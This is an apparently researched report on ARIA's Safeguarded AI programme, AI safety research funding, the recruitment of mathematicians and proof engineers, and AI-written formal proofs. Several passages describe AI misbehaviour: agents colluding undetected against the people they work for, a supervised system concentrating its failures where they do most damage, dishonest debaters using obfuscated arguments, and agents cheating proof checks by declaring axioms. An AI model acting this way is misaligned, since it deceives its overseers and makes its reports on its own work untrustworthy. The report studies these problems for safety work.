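| Category theory and string diagrams | 10 | Fabio Zanasi (University College London) wants a complete set of rules for diagrams of processes that involve chance |
| Logic, type theory and the meaning of programs | 6 | Yoshida (Oxford) is designing types that make each part of a distributed system follow a protocol |
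| Verification and certificates | 4 | Radu Calinescu (York) is building a framework for defining and verifying world models that involve chance |
| Learning theory and complex systems | 2 | Fernando Rosas (Sussex) studies how much detail a world model needs |

Category theory is the mathematical study of how structures of any kind relate and combine. In a string diagram, boxes stand for processes and wires for what passes between them. The fog example would have a box for the weather, a box for each of the two sensors, and a wire from the weather to each sensor. Mathematicians have precise rules for when two diagrams describe the same process, so they can simplify a diagram as they would an equation.

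Almost half the projects use this mathematics because Dalrymple did not want to choose a single modelling language. Engineers describe power lines with differential equations, factories with diagrams called Petri nets, and sensor errors with probabilities. He asked for a common framework for expressing all of these and combining the results. Nora Ammann, who took over the programme from Dalrymple in 2026, compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most of today's databases. The relational model was unusually successful, and most proposals for a universal language never find many users.

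The list includes no safety engineering, and none of the project descriptions mentions a hazard analysis or a safety case. Only one, by Vanessa Kosoy of the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, mentions AI that may reach or surpass human-level intelligence. Most of the others continue research that their leaders might have done anyway, now aimed at a shared goal. ARIA therefore didn't need to persuade the leaders that AI is dangerous, as MIRI had to do with its recruits, and it can't assume that they will stay in AI safety after the funding ends.

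ARIA asked for a larger commitment from the people who would build software from this theory. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million call to fund three to six teams for 27 or 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. ARIA was willing to let early-career researchers lead projects. It was also willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, which would leave a professor who kept their university post little time for other work there.

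### Random functions and quasi-Borel spaces

Ohad Kammar's project at Edinburgh was about a gap in the mathematics of probability that appears when programs handle functions. In Dalrymple's specification, the world model takes a controller as its input. The controller is a function from observations to actions, so the world model is a higher-order function, meaning one that takes another function as input. If the controller is also uncertain, for example because its training involved chance, the specification concerns a random function.

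Ordinary probability theory describes a random quantity by listing the sets of outcomes that have a probability. For a random number, these include every interval, such as "between 2 and 3", and every set that can be built from intervals in countably many steps. These are called Borel sets, and a function compatible with them is called measurable. Nearly every function that someone can write down is measurable. But in 1961, Robert Aumann proved that no similar list works for the set of all measurable functions from numbers to numbers. Whichever sets one chooses, evaluating a function at a point is not a measurable operation, so the value of a random function at a random point may have no well-defined probabilities.

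In 2017, Kammar, Staton and two colleagues found a way around this in *A convenient category for higher-order probability theory*. Instead of listing sets of outcomes, they list the permitted ways to generate a random outcome from a random number, the seed. A quasi-Borel space is a set $X$ with a collection $M$ of functions from the real numbers to $X$ that satisfies three rules:

- Every constant function is in $M$, so an outcome that ignores the seed is allowed.
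- If $\alpha$ is in $M$ and $f$ is a measurable function from numbers to numbers, then $r \mapsto \alpha(f(r))$ is in $M$, so one may transform the seed first.
- If one divides the number line into countably many Borel sets and uses a different member of $M$ on each, the result is in $M$, so a program may branch on the seed.

A probability distribution on $X$ consists of a member of $M$ and an ordinary distribution for the seed.

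With this definition, functions are no harder to handle than numbers. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how quickly a camera gets worse with distance. They draw $r$ at random between 0 and 1 and assume that the camera misses an object at $x$ metres with probability $rx/100$, for distances up to 100 metres. Each seed $r$ gives a whole curve. For functions from numbers to numbers, $M$ contains a generator if its value is measurable in $r$ and $x$ together. This holds for $rx/100$, so the engineer has a random function, and its value at 50 metres is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

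Kammar planned to turn this theory into a small formal language, with types that software can check and a format for tracking changes to a model. Other teams could then translate between their languages and his. One candidate for translation was the language of imprecise probability, in which modellers give a range for a probability they don't know exactly, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for the emergency brake. A shared foundation would help the teams prove that their translations preserve meaning. It would not make inference faster, so it would not help with models that are too large for today's algorithms.

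### A certificate for a flood tank

Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham is more directly related to the verifier. He studies supermartingale certificates, which are compact proofs that a system involving chance is unlikely to fail.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump of a flood tank. In the world model, the water level ranges from 0 to 10. Each minute, it falls by one with probability 3/4 and rises by one with probability 1/4. The job is finished at level 0, and the tank overflows at level 10. The water starts at level 3. The gatekeeper accepts the network only if the probability of an overflow is below one in 1,000.

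An AI system proposes a danger score for each level $k$:

$$V(k) = 3^{\,k-10}.$$

The score is 1 when the tank overflows and shrinks to a third with each level below that. The checker computes what the score will be one minute later, on average:

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 3V(k) + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac13 V(k) = V(k).$$

The expected score therefore never rises. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. Now let $p$ be the probability of an overflow. The score ends at 1 with probability $p$ and is never negative, so its expected final value is at least $p$. That value can't be higher than the score at the start, which gives

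$$p \le V(3) = 3^{-7} = \frac{1}{2187}.$$

The gatekeeper accepts the network. The exact probability is about 1 in 2,271, so the bound is tight and easy to compute. If the water starts at level 4, the bound rises to 1 in 729, and the gatekeeper switches the pump to the backup controller.

A second calculation shows that the pumping eventually ends. The level falls by half a step per minute on average, so pumping from level 3 takes at most six minutes on average. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes reach-avoid supermartingales, which prove that a system probably reaches its goal and probably avoids danger on the way.

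Finding a suitable score can take a lot of searching, but here the checker only has to repeat one line of arithmetic for each level from 1 to 9. An untrusted system can therefore do the searching, as in the arrangement Schumann described to MIRI.

The level in a real tank varies continuously rather than in ten steps, and nobody can guess a formula for a power grid with thousands of changing quantities. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann expects AI systems to learn such scores instead, with a neural network as the certificate. Giacobbe and Abate had already worked on this in a 2021 paper on Lyapunov functions, the corresponding certificates for stability. For such a certificate, the checker has to confirm an inequality at every point of a continuous region, which is a neural network verification problem. Verification methods still only work on networks of limited size,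 but that limit applies to the controller and the certificate, not to the AI system that found them.

With the grant, Giacobbe wants to cover more complicated requirements, which engineers write in temporal logic. One example is "whenever the water passes level 7, it later falls below level 3, however long the system runs". He aims for a theory that includes all existing supermartingale certificates as special cases.

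### What the theory teams have produced

ARIA wanted the 22 projects to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Under its timetable, the theorists would give this definition to the software teams in September 2026, and the teams would finish the software about a year later. In May 2026, Ammann still described the definition as something the programme aimed to deliver.

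By August 2026, ARIA had marked 15 of the projects as active on its *Safeguarded AI* page, including Giacobbe's, and seven as closed, including Kammar's. The labels don't show whether a closed project reached its goal. At least one active project seems to have changed direction. Alex Kavvos of Bristol began with two-dimensional Kripke semantics, a topic in logic, and his project is now titled "Event Structures as World Models".

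Individual results are easier to find than joint ones. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead ARIA projects, on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system. Ammann doesn't say whether the grants paid for the paper. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues found that a theory for combining verified parts was among the things missing. Ammann's list also includes CatColab, a shared online tool for building formal models, by the Topos Institute. Myers works at the institute's British sister organisation.

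These outputs are reasonable for less than two years of theoretical work, but they give little indication of whether the teams can agree on one framework. Agreeing is harder than publishing separately because most teams joined with a framework they already preferred.

### Can anyone write the world model?

The certificate for the flood tank assumes that the water rises with probability 1/4, just as the braking argument assumed a dry road. If debris partly blocks the pump and that probability rises to 1/3, the probability of an overflow is about 0.7%, 15 times higher than under the original assumption.

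Hatfield-Dodds makes this his main objection to guaranteed safe AI. In his view, its proponents haven't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require machines that synthesize DNA to prove each sequence safe for humans. He estimates that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does, and the proof would need quantum chemistry as well.

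Dalrymple and his colleagues had anticipated the general worry, though not this example. Part of their answer is that a world model can admit what its authors don't know. Suppose the engineers state only that the chance of rising water is at most 1/3. The score $2^{\,k-10}$ then works for every pump in that range, because if the chance of a rise is $q$, the expected score changes by a factor of

$$2q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac32 q \le 1.$$

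From level 3, the bound is 1 in 128. It covers the blocked pump but is far above the threshold, so the gatekeeper rejects a controller that may be safe. If the bound allowed for too much uncertainty, the gatekeeper would never approve anything.

To limit what a model has to cover, Dalrymple also suggested starting with power grids, clinical trials and supply chains, and modelling only what matters for the task. Even this takes a lot of work. HASH, a start-up that models drug supply chains for the programme, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Dalrymple expected AI systems to do much of the drafting under expert supervision. To catch errors that get through anyway, Ammann wants monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system is running. A monitor on the flood tank would record the water rising in about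 a third of all minutes instead of the quarter the model predicts, although it would need a few hundred minutes of data to detect the difference reliably.

Ammann partly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. This shift is still progress if an expert can inspect a page of stated assumptions more easily than a trained network. That seems likely for pumps and grids, where engineers have worked with mathematical models for decades. Hatfield-Dodds is right about DNA synthesis, since auditing can't replace missing biological knowledge. The objection is also strong against Dalrymple's long-term hope, in his 2023 document, for models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. The near-term applications don't depend on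 that hope, but protection against a very capable AI system acting freely in the world might.

### The £18 million award

The mathematicians could define the languages, but ARIA wanted a new organisation to adapt AI systems to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that pass the check. In April 2025 it offered £1 million in total for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months on a plan, and it funded a handful. In June, a second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered a single award of £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027. Teams that had not received planning money could also apply.

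The winner had to be a UK-based non-profit with excellent cybersecurity, and had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. Companies and universities could set up an affiliated non-profit but could not run the work themselves. Applicants had up to 40 pages to explain how they would govern the organisation and up to ten for the technical plan. ARIA insisted on the governance explanation because the AI systems could do serious damage in the wrong hands. It also reserved the right to choose nobody. Unlike the theory grants, which had let researchers stay where they were, this award required a founding team, a chief executive and top machine-learning staff within months.

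ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, showed the same. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon emerge without ARIA's help. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

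His argument about capabilities is good. A non-profit with £18 million would have struggled to keep up with companies that spend billions, and a proof checker works equally well with a commercial model. But ARIA had also wanted the organisation to keep powerful AI contained in a secure facility and release only narrower systems with guarantees, which commercial progress doesn't replace. ARIA later acknowledged that events had refuted its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

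ARIA moved the £18 million to the software tools and their theory. This was slightly more than the total it had planned for the main software teams (£14.2 million) and the theorists' first year (£3.5 million). ARIA had thus dropped the machine-learning part of the programme and expanded the part that employs mathematicians and verification researchers. Dalrymple also widened the programme's scope from physical systems to software and hardware, and suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. He expected AI companies to use the tools for training their models, because tests are easier to game than a proof that has to cover every case.

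The change makes it harder to settle another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't expect such software to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he thinks people will keep using general AI systems and someone will have to deal with their risks. Dalrymple had meant to answer this by experiment. The machine-learning team was supposed to produce a controller for an important system, at least in simulation, that came with guarantees and outperformed uncertified controllers. He hoped that if gatekeepers could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and end the most dangerous period within 15 years, countries might agree to use powerful AI only behind them. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and she made society's resilience to attacks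 and accidents the programme's main aim. ARIA had also cancelled the next round of grants for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Events have so far supported Hatfield-Dodds's view on whether people will accept gatekeepers for general AI.

The programme's leadership changed in the same period. Ammann, who came from AI safety, had worked on the programme since before its launch and became its director in 2026, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. Before joining the programme, she founded Principles of Intelligence, an organisation that brings physicists and neuroscientists together with AI researchers. Fisher, who came from formal methods and had managed DARPA's programmes on verified vehicles and probabilistic programming, became ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS, the vehicle programme, as evidence that formally verified software can be made secure.

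The theorists and software teams kept the same contracts, funding and objectives throughout, but the applicants for the £18 million award had prepared proposals of up to 50 pages for an organisation that ARIA no longer wanted.

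## How other institutes recruit mathematicians and proof specialists, 2023 to 2026

Most of the researchers ARIA funded were already doing work that fitted its programme. Other institutes have tried to reach specialists who may never have thought about AI safety. Some publish open problems in the language of one discipline. Others run courses and fellowships, advertise jobs, or try to increase the number of people who can do verification. Many report how many people applied, but few report what those people did afterwards.

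### A research call sorted by discipline

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks. AISI groups its research questions by discipline in *Our priority research areas* and suggests that readers go straight to their own. The disciplines include complexity theory, learning theory, game theory, cognitive science and probabilistic methods such as low-probability estimation. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI deliberately chose areas that it thinks safety researchers underrate. It suggests that people who know formal logic look for ways to break an AI system's written reasoning into numbered claims with defined terms, so that a person or a proof checker can examine each one.

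UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem takes, to work out when people or weaker AI systems can successfully supervise stronger ones. Many plans for training safe AI rely on such supervision. One such plan is debate. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, and a human judge has time to check only one step. The judge asks both systems what value they had halfway through. If their answers differ, their first disagreement lies in the first half, and otherwise it lies in the second. Repeating this on the half with the first disagreement leaves a single step after 20 questions, and the judge checks it.

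Complexity theorists have studied contests of this kind, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. They have to learn how the method might fail with AI systems. Most questions don't divide up as neatly as a calculation, and a dishonest system could offer a long argument whose error its opponent can't locate. UK AISI's alignment team calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, and in some debates it means an honest system needs far more computation than a dishonest one.

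AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund started with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The £27 million comes to about £450,000 per project, more than three times the average grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

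Some of the winners come from well outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's choices, and they plan to apply this theory to AI systems. One of their topics is what designers should make an AI system remember or forget, a choice employers don't have with human staff. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

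The number of applications shows that researchers from many fields will work on alignment if someone pays for it. Whether they will stay is unknown, because AISI announced the grants only in February 2026 and does not seem to have published results for the whole group. A mathematician who spends a year learning the field on one grant also needs something to apply for when it ends. AISI had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but by August it considered a similar programme unlikely that year. It still planned other academic grants.

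### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In *Math for AI Safety*, the Cornell University mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) also sorts problems by discipline. The paper presents eight open problems for mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, grouped under logic and game theory, probability, algebra, and analysis and geometry. The problem for logicians concerns a game between two programs.

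In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get three points if they cooperate and one point if they defect, while a lone defector gets five and the player who cooperated gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with one point each. The reasoning changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would get three points each, but the program would defect if the other's code had a single extra space.

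In 2014, six researchers, including MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, described a better program called FairBot. It cooperates if and only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a theorem in logic, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

FairBot's proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any proof as a number, so the axioms can also express facts about proofs. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof". (In the braking specification, the same symbol meant "at every moment".) By Löb's theorem,

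$$\text{if the axioms prove } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then they prove } \varphi.$$

Let $\varphi$ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each FairBot eventually finds it and cooperates, so $\varphi$ is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. By Löb's theorem, they also prove $\varphi$, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about such programs, there is no proof that a defecting opponent cooperates, so that opponent gains nothing against FairBot.

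Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Then $\Box\psi$ is also provable from the axioms, and so is $\varphi$, which follows from $\psi$ and $\Box\psi$ together. So $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\varphi$, which by assumption implies $\varphi$. This proves $\psi$, because $\psi$ is equivalent to "$\Box\psi$ implies $\varphi$". Since $\psi$ now has a proof, $\Box\psi$ holds, and $\varphi$ follows.

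A real program can't search forever, so Andrew Critch, who also works on these games, analysed a FairBot that gives up after checking every proof of length $k$ or less. Two copies of it cooperate if $k$ is large enough, and Levine wants to know how large $k$ must be. He also asks more generally how many symbols the shortest proof of $P$ might need, given a proof of $\Box P \to P$ with $k$ symbols. Each step in the argument for Löb's theorem adds some length, especially the step that uses the axioms to confirm a proof of $\psi$, because that requires going through the proof itself. Levine hopes for a bound that is polynomial in $k$ and the length of $P$, with explicit constants. As a first exercise, he suggests programming the search for a very simple proof system and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which two given programs cooperate.

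A proof theorist already knows Löb's theorem, the encoding of proofs as numbers and ways to bound the length of a proof. A proof engineer can check the results by machine, and Duclaux and colleagues have already formalized games of this kind in Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs. Neither specialist needs to know how to train a neural network, but both have to learn why the answer might matter. AI agents that negotiate for people could use readable code to make promises that others can trust. Levine warns that they could also use it to collude undetected against the people they work for.

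AI systems helped write the problems. In July 2026, Levine ran Anthropic's Claude Fable overnight, and it produced about 200 pages of them. He then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. While checking the FairBot problem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version of it in Lean.

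Levine's paper dates from 13 September 2026, so it is too early to say whether it has brought anyone into the field. The outcome should be easy to follow, because Levine collects solutions in a public repository and Mario Brčić maintains a separate atlas of Lean proofs that includes verdicts on the submissions.

### Problems that suit the discipline

A logician could solve the FairBot problem without making any AI system safer. FairBot has to prove what its opponent will do, and today's AI agents run on neural networks far too large for existing verification tools. Searching for a proof is also hopeless unless the proof is very short, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about $10^{130}$ strings of length 100. The programs could avoid the search by sending each other proofs to check, but someone would still have to find those proofs. Levine presents the result as a proof of concept and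 mentions less demanding strategies, such as running the opponent's code to see what it does.

UK AISI's alignment team describes a less obvious way that learning theory can fail to address the safety problem. Suppose a theorem guarantees that an AI system under supervision answers honestly 99.9% of the time, which allows 1,000 failures in a million answers. Learning theorists usually treat failures as random, in which case most would fall on unimportant questions. But a system that was trying to cause harm might save all 1,000 for the questions where a false answer does the most damage. The theorem would still hold, so a newcomer used to working with random errors could easily think the problem was solved.

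Levine's problem on how trained systems behave in new situations is based on an observed failure. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Levine reduces the game to one dimension, trains a small network to play it with the coin in a random place in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training games, and asks how likely the network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". Mathematicians can answer this for linear rules, where the result depends on how the game is encoded as numbers, but not for a two-layer network, even one with only two units in its hidden layer. An answer wouldn't transfer directly to a large model, but it would be about something that does go wrong in training.

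The institutes differ in how carefully they screen out irrelevant problems. UK AISI assessed every application for relevance and, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks with a research sponsor to improve the proposal. Levine relied partly on an AI model's judgement that a problem was plausibly relevant, which seems a weaker check. But importance isn't enough, as MIRI found with a problem it couldn't state precisely. A newcomer needs a problem that is precise enough to work on and closely related to a way AI systems fail. The coin problem comes closer to this than FairBot does.

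### Courses and fellowships

Mathematicians who want to choose their own problem have to learn the field first. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week programme on AI safety in late 2025, and its announcement, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, stated that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, now teaches a full-time course for such people, the Iliad Intensive. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first course, held in London in April 2026. Five more courses were due by November, each with around 35 participants according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

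Participants receive $5,000 for travel and housing. Iliad selects them by "estimated mathematical strength", according to its *Announcing* (2026), and does not require prior work on AI safety. The April course had 20 one-day modules. One covered Löb's theorem and the obstacle it creates for AI systems that rewrite themselves, the problem Ramana Kumar had worked on with his 2015 grant. Another covered worst-case proofs about neural networks and ended with a warning that their bounds become too loose to be useful even for simple models. A verification specialist might find this module the most valuable.

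Most participants liked the course and would recommend it, though Iliad also published complaints from some that the teaching was uneven and doubts about the choice of topics. Iliad has apparently not yet reported what the first participants did next, but it is expanding. It also runs a fellowship of about three months in which participants do research with a mentor, and it scheduled four new groups to start between September and December 2026. The last two finish in February and March 2027. Iliad (2026) justified adding the groups by saying that "timelines are short", meaning that very capable AI may arrive soon.

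Nora Ammann's former organisation, Principles of Intelligence (once called PIBBSS), has a longer record of recruiting from other fields. Each summer it pairs researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors for three months. In 2026 it offered $4,000 a month and help with housing in London, according to the organisation.

Martinez Suñé, a 2024 PIBBSS fellow, came from formal methods. His doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires was on verifying distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate on a task. During the fellowship he combined a language model with automated planning software to produce plans with measurable safety guarantees. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 credits the fellowship with a postdoctoral offer he received from a leading university. He later developed a safety benchmark called SafePlanBench. This is the clearest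 public example of a fellowship bringing a proof specialist into AI safety, though the organisers naturally chose a success to write about. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2023 mentions former fellows at OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, but not how many there were or what they had studied.

MATS, a much larger fellowship, takes about 120 people at a time and had around 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. With about 18 applicants per place, it has little need to advertise for people in general, but it has looked for verification work. In late 2024, its *Provably safe AI* listed a project with Yoshua Bengio on using AI to write world models, or to build small agents that come with proofs. MATS has not published how many proof specialists have applied or been admitted, and the same seems to be true of SPAR, which also matches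 newcomers with mentors.

Figures on what fellows do later aren't broken down by discipline, so they can't show whether logicians and proof engineers are more or less likely to stay in AI safety than machine-learning engineers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine programmes, including MATS and PIBBSS, and finds about 80% still working in AI safety. That number is preliminary and probably too high, because the sample includes people who were still in a fellowship. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which counts as staying in the field but isn't a job. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from those who were successful and still involved.

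### Hiring a verification scientist

The Beneficial AI Foundation advertised for a research scientist to work with Max Tegmark, remotely or near MIT, for $70,000 to $180,000 a year. The scientist would use AI tools to speed up formal verification. The foundation's idea is to have AI systems turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, prove the code correct, and then use it instead of the network. Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete with neural networks.

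In the advertisement, which Helia posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the foundation asked for substantial experience in formal verification, ideally with a doctorate. The ideal candidate would also worry that human-level AI is not many decades away and that current approaches to safety may be inadequate. Each condition is reasonable, but few people meet them all. The number of formal methods experts worldwide was estimated in 2006 at fewer than 5,000. If one in 50 of them shared these worries, the foundation would have had fewer than 100 people to choose from, most of whom already had jobs. ARIA and AISI did not require applicants for their grants to share these worries.

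Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that promotes AI systems with provable properties, advertised two more senior jobs and didn't require applicants to worry about AI either. For one of them, *Formal Verification and AI Research Lead*, at $150,000 to $200,000, it asked for peer-reviewed publications on using machine learning for formal methods and treated knowledge of Lean or Coq as a bonus. A machine-learning researcher with a few papers on automated proof could therefore have qualified, while an engineer who had spent ten years on proofs like those for seL4 might not have.

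Atlas Computing's *Formal Verification and AI Research Director* offers $180,000 to $230,000 for a research director, who would have had less time for proofs. The most important goal for the first year is to design a set of research directions and help funders plan theirs, followed by persuading funders to pay for a larger team, and then advancing the research. This makes sense for a very small organisation, but it means asking one of the field's scarce experts to spend much of the year raising money.

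None of these advertisements is dated, and neither organisation seems to have published who took the jobs or what they achieved. MIRI's hiring drive was secretive but is better documented, because MIRI at least named many of its recruits.

### Training more verification specialists

Employers can also try to increase the number of people they can hire. The nonprofit Atlas Computing says in *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a plan from 2024 or later, that shortages of funding, talent and job opportunities hold formal verification back. It wants to educate policymakers, inspire students and coach researchers to start companies. Atlas is right to treat the three shortages together, because students have little reason to learn verification if nobody will employ them afterwards. But the plan sets no target for the number of students or companies, and Atlas doesn't appear to have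 reported any results from it.

Universities have also begun to teach some of this material. The Fields Academy in Toronto offers a graduate course for 2026–27, *Mathematics for AI Safety*, which recommends Iliad's curriculum as reading. One of the course's 12 weeks covers formal verification, guarantees for neural networks and the monitoring of deployed systems. In a week, students can learn what these methods do, but not how to verify a real program.

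The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. A student whom Atlas inspired in 2024 might start a doctorate in 2026 and be ready to work around 2031. Atlas also wants AI tools to write specifications, programs and proofs so that people can build verified systems with far less expertise. It cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as comparable ordinary code. If the tools work well, many more companies may want verified software, but each may need fewer specialists to produce it.

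## How AI-written proofs change the demand for specialists, 2025 to 2026

By mid-2026, the best AI systems could write proofs for most of the small programs researchers tested them on. Whether this raises or lowers the need for proof engineers depends on how much of their work is writing proofs, and on how many more organisations will want verified software once proofs are cheap.

### How a language model works with a proof checker

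Language models often make mistakes in proofs, but a proof assistant catches them, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt.

Suppose a model has to prove in Lean that $0 + n = n$ for every whole number $n$. Lean defines addition by two rules, $n + 0 = n$ and $n + (k+1) = (n+k)+1$. The model might first claim that the statement is true by definition. Lean rejects this because the first rule covers a zero on the right, not on the left. After reading the error message, the model might try a proof by induction, which Lean accepts. For $n = 0$, the first rule gives $0 + 0 = 0$. If $0 + k = k$, the second rule gives $0 + (k+1) = (0+k)+1 = k+1$.

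Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small program that implements only the basic rules of logic, has checked every step. Errors in the model, its search tools or most of Lean can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof. A bug in the kernel could still cause Lean to accept one. Such bugs have turned up in proof assistants, but rarely, since a kernel is short enough for experts to examine closely.

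A model can also appear to succeed without proving anything. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof to fill later or declare a new axiom, so a model can declare the desired conclusion as an axiom. Researchers who test models therefore reject any answer with a gap or an unapproved axiom.

### What AI systems could prove in 2026

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave language models 423 small programming tasks in Lean, each with a finished specification, and had them write both the program and the proof. With five attempts per task, no extended reasoning and no way to look anything up, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%. When Yao let it reason at length, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% within ten model calls per task and 95.0% within 50. Yao estimates that the ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423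 tasks.

The extra calls helped most on the hardest tasks, 62 exercises in arithmetic with the very large numbers that cryptography uses. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of them in its first 20 calls and another 22 in the next ten. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini solved eight in its first ten calls and only three more in the next 40. Six models that anyone can download did poorly in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), though they had only one attempt at each of 100 theorems. The best proved 12, and three proved none.

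Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 existing software projects into Lean tasks with a total of 2,705 specifications. A typical specification requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. AI agents had 90 minutes per project to write the functions and prove every specification. A project counted as solved only if the agent proved all of its specifications, because a missing proof may hide a bug. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but solved 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight.

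The unsolved projects needed the kind of planning that made the seL4 proof hard. An agent had to find facts that many functions rely on, prove them once and build the other proofs on them. Such supporting theorems typically made up about three-quarters of the proof text in the solved projects. Other runs succeeded 84% of the time on specifications that one agent had proved without a supporting theorem, compared with 51% on those where its proof needed a chain of four or more. The grading software rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications because the agent had tried to cheat.

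AI provers' skill at mathematics doesn't fully carry over to software either. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 proof tasks from existing Lean software projects for *VeriSoftBench* and found that provers tuned for mathematics did poorly on them. A mathematical proof can usually draw on a large public library, while a proof about software depends on definitions that exist only in the project being verified.

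AI may also change which verification tools are worth learning. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent used Rocq to write and prove the core of an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq and finished within 30 minutes. A matching attempt in Dafny, a language that leaves most of the proving to an SMT solver, didn't finish in that time. A solver that runs out of time gives little information about what went wrong, whereas Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved. Proof assistants such as Rocq used to require the most human work of any verification tool, but they may be easier for AI systems to use. One pair of runs is weak evidence, though the explanation makes sense.

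### What the checker cannot catch

The kernel checks that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification expresses what anyone wanted. For example, a program that always returns an empty list meets a sorting specification that requires only ordered output.

An engineer might repair this by also requiring the output to have the same length as the input and to contain the same values. That is still too weak. Given 3, 1, 3, a program could return 1, 1, 3, which is in order, has three items and contains only ones and threes. The output has to be a rearrangement of the input, so the specification must count how often each value occurs:

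$$\mathrm{count}(v, \text{output}) = \mathrm{count}(v, \text{input}) \quad \text{for every value } v.$$

Experts also overlook missing requirements in specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The correct version also requires every common element to appear in the result.

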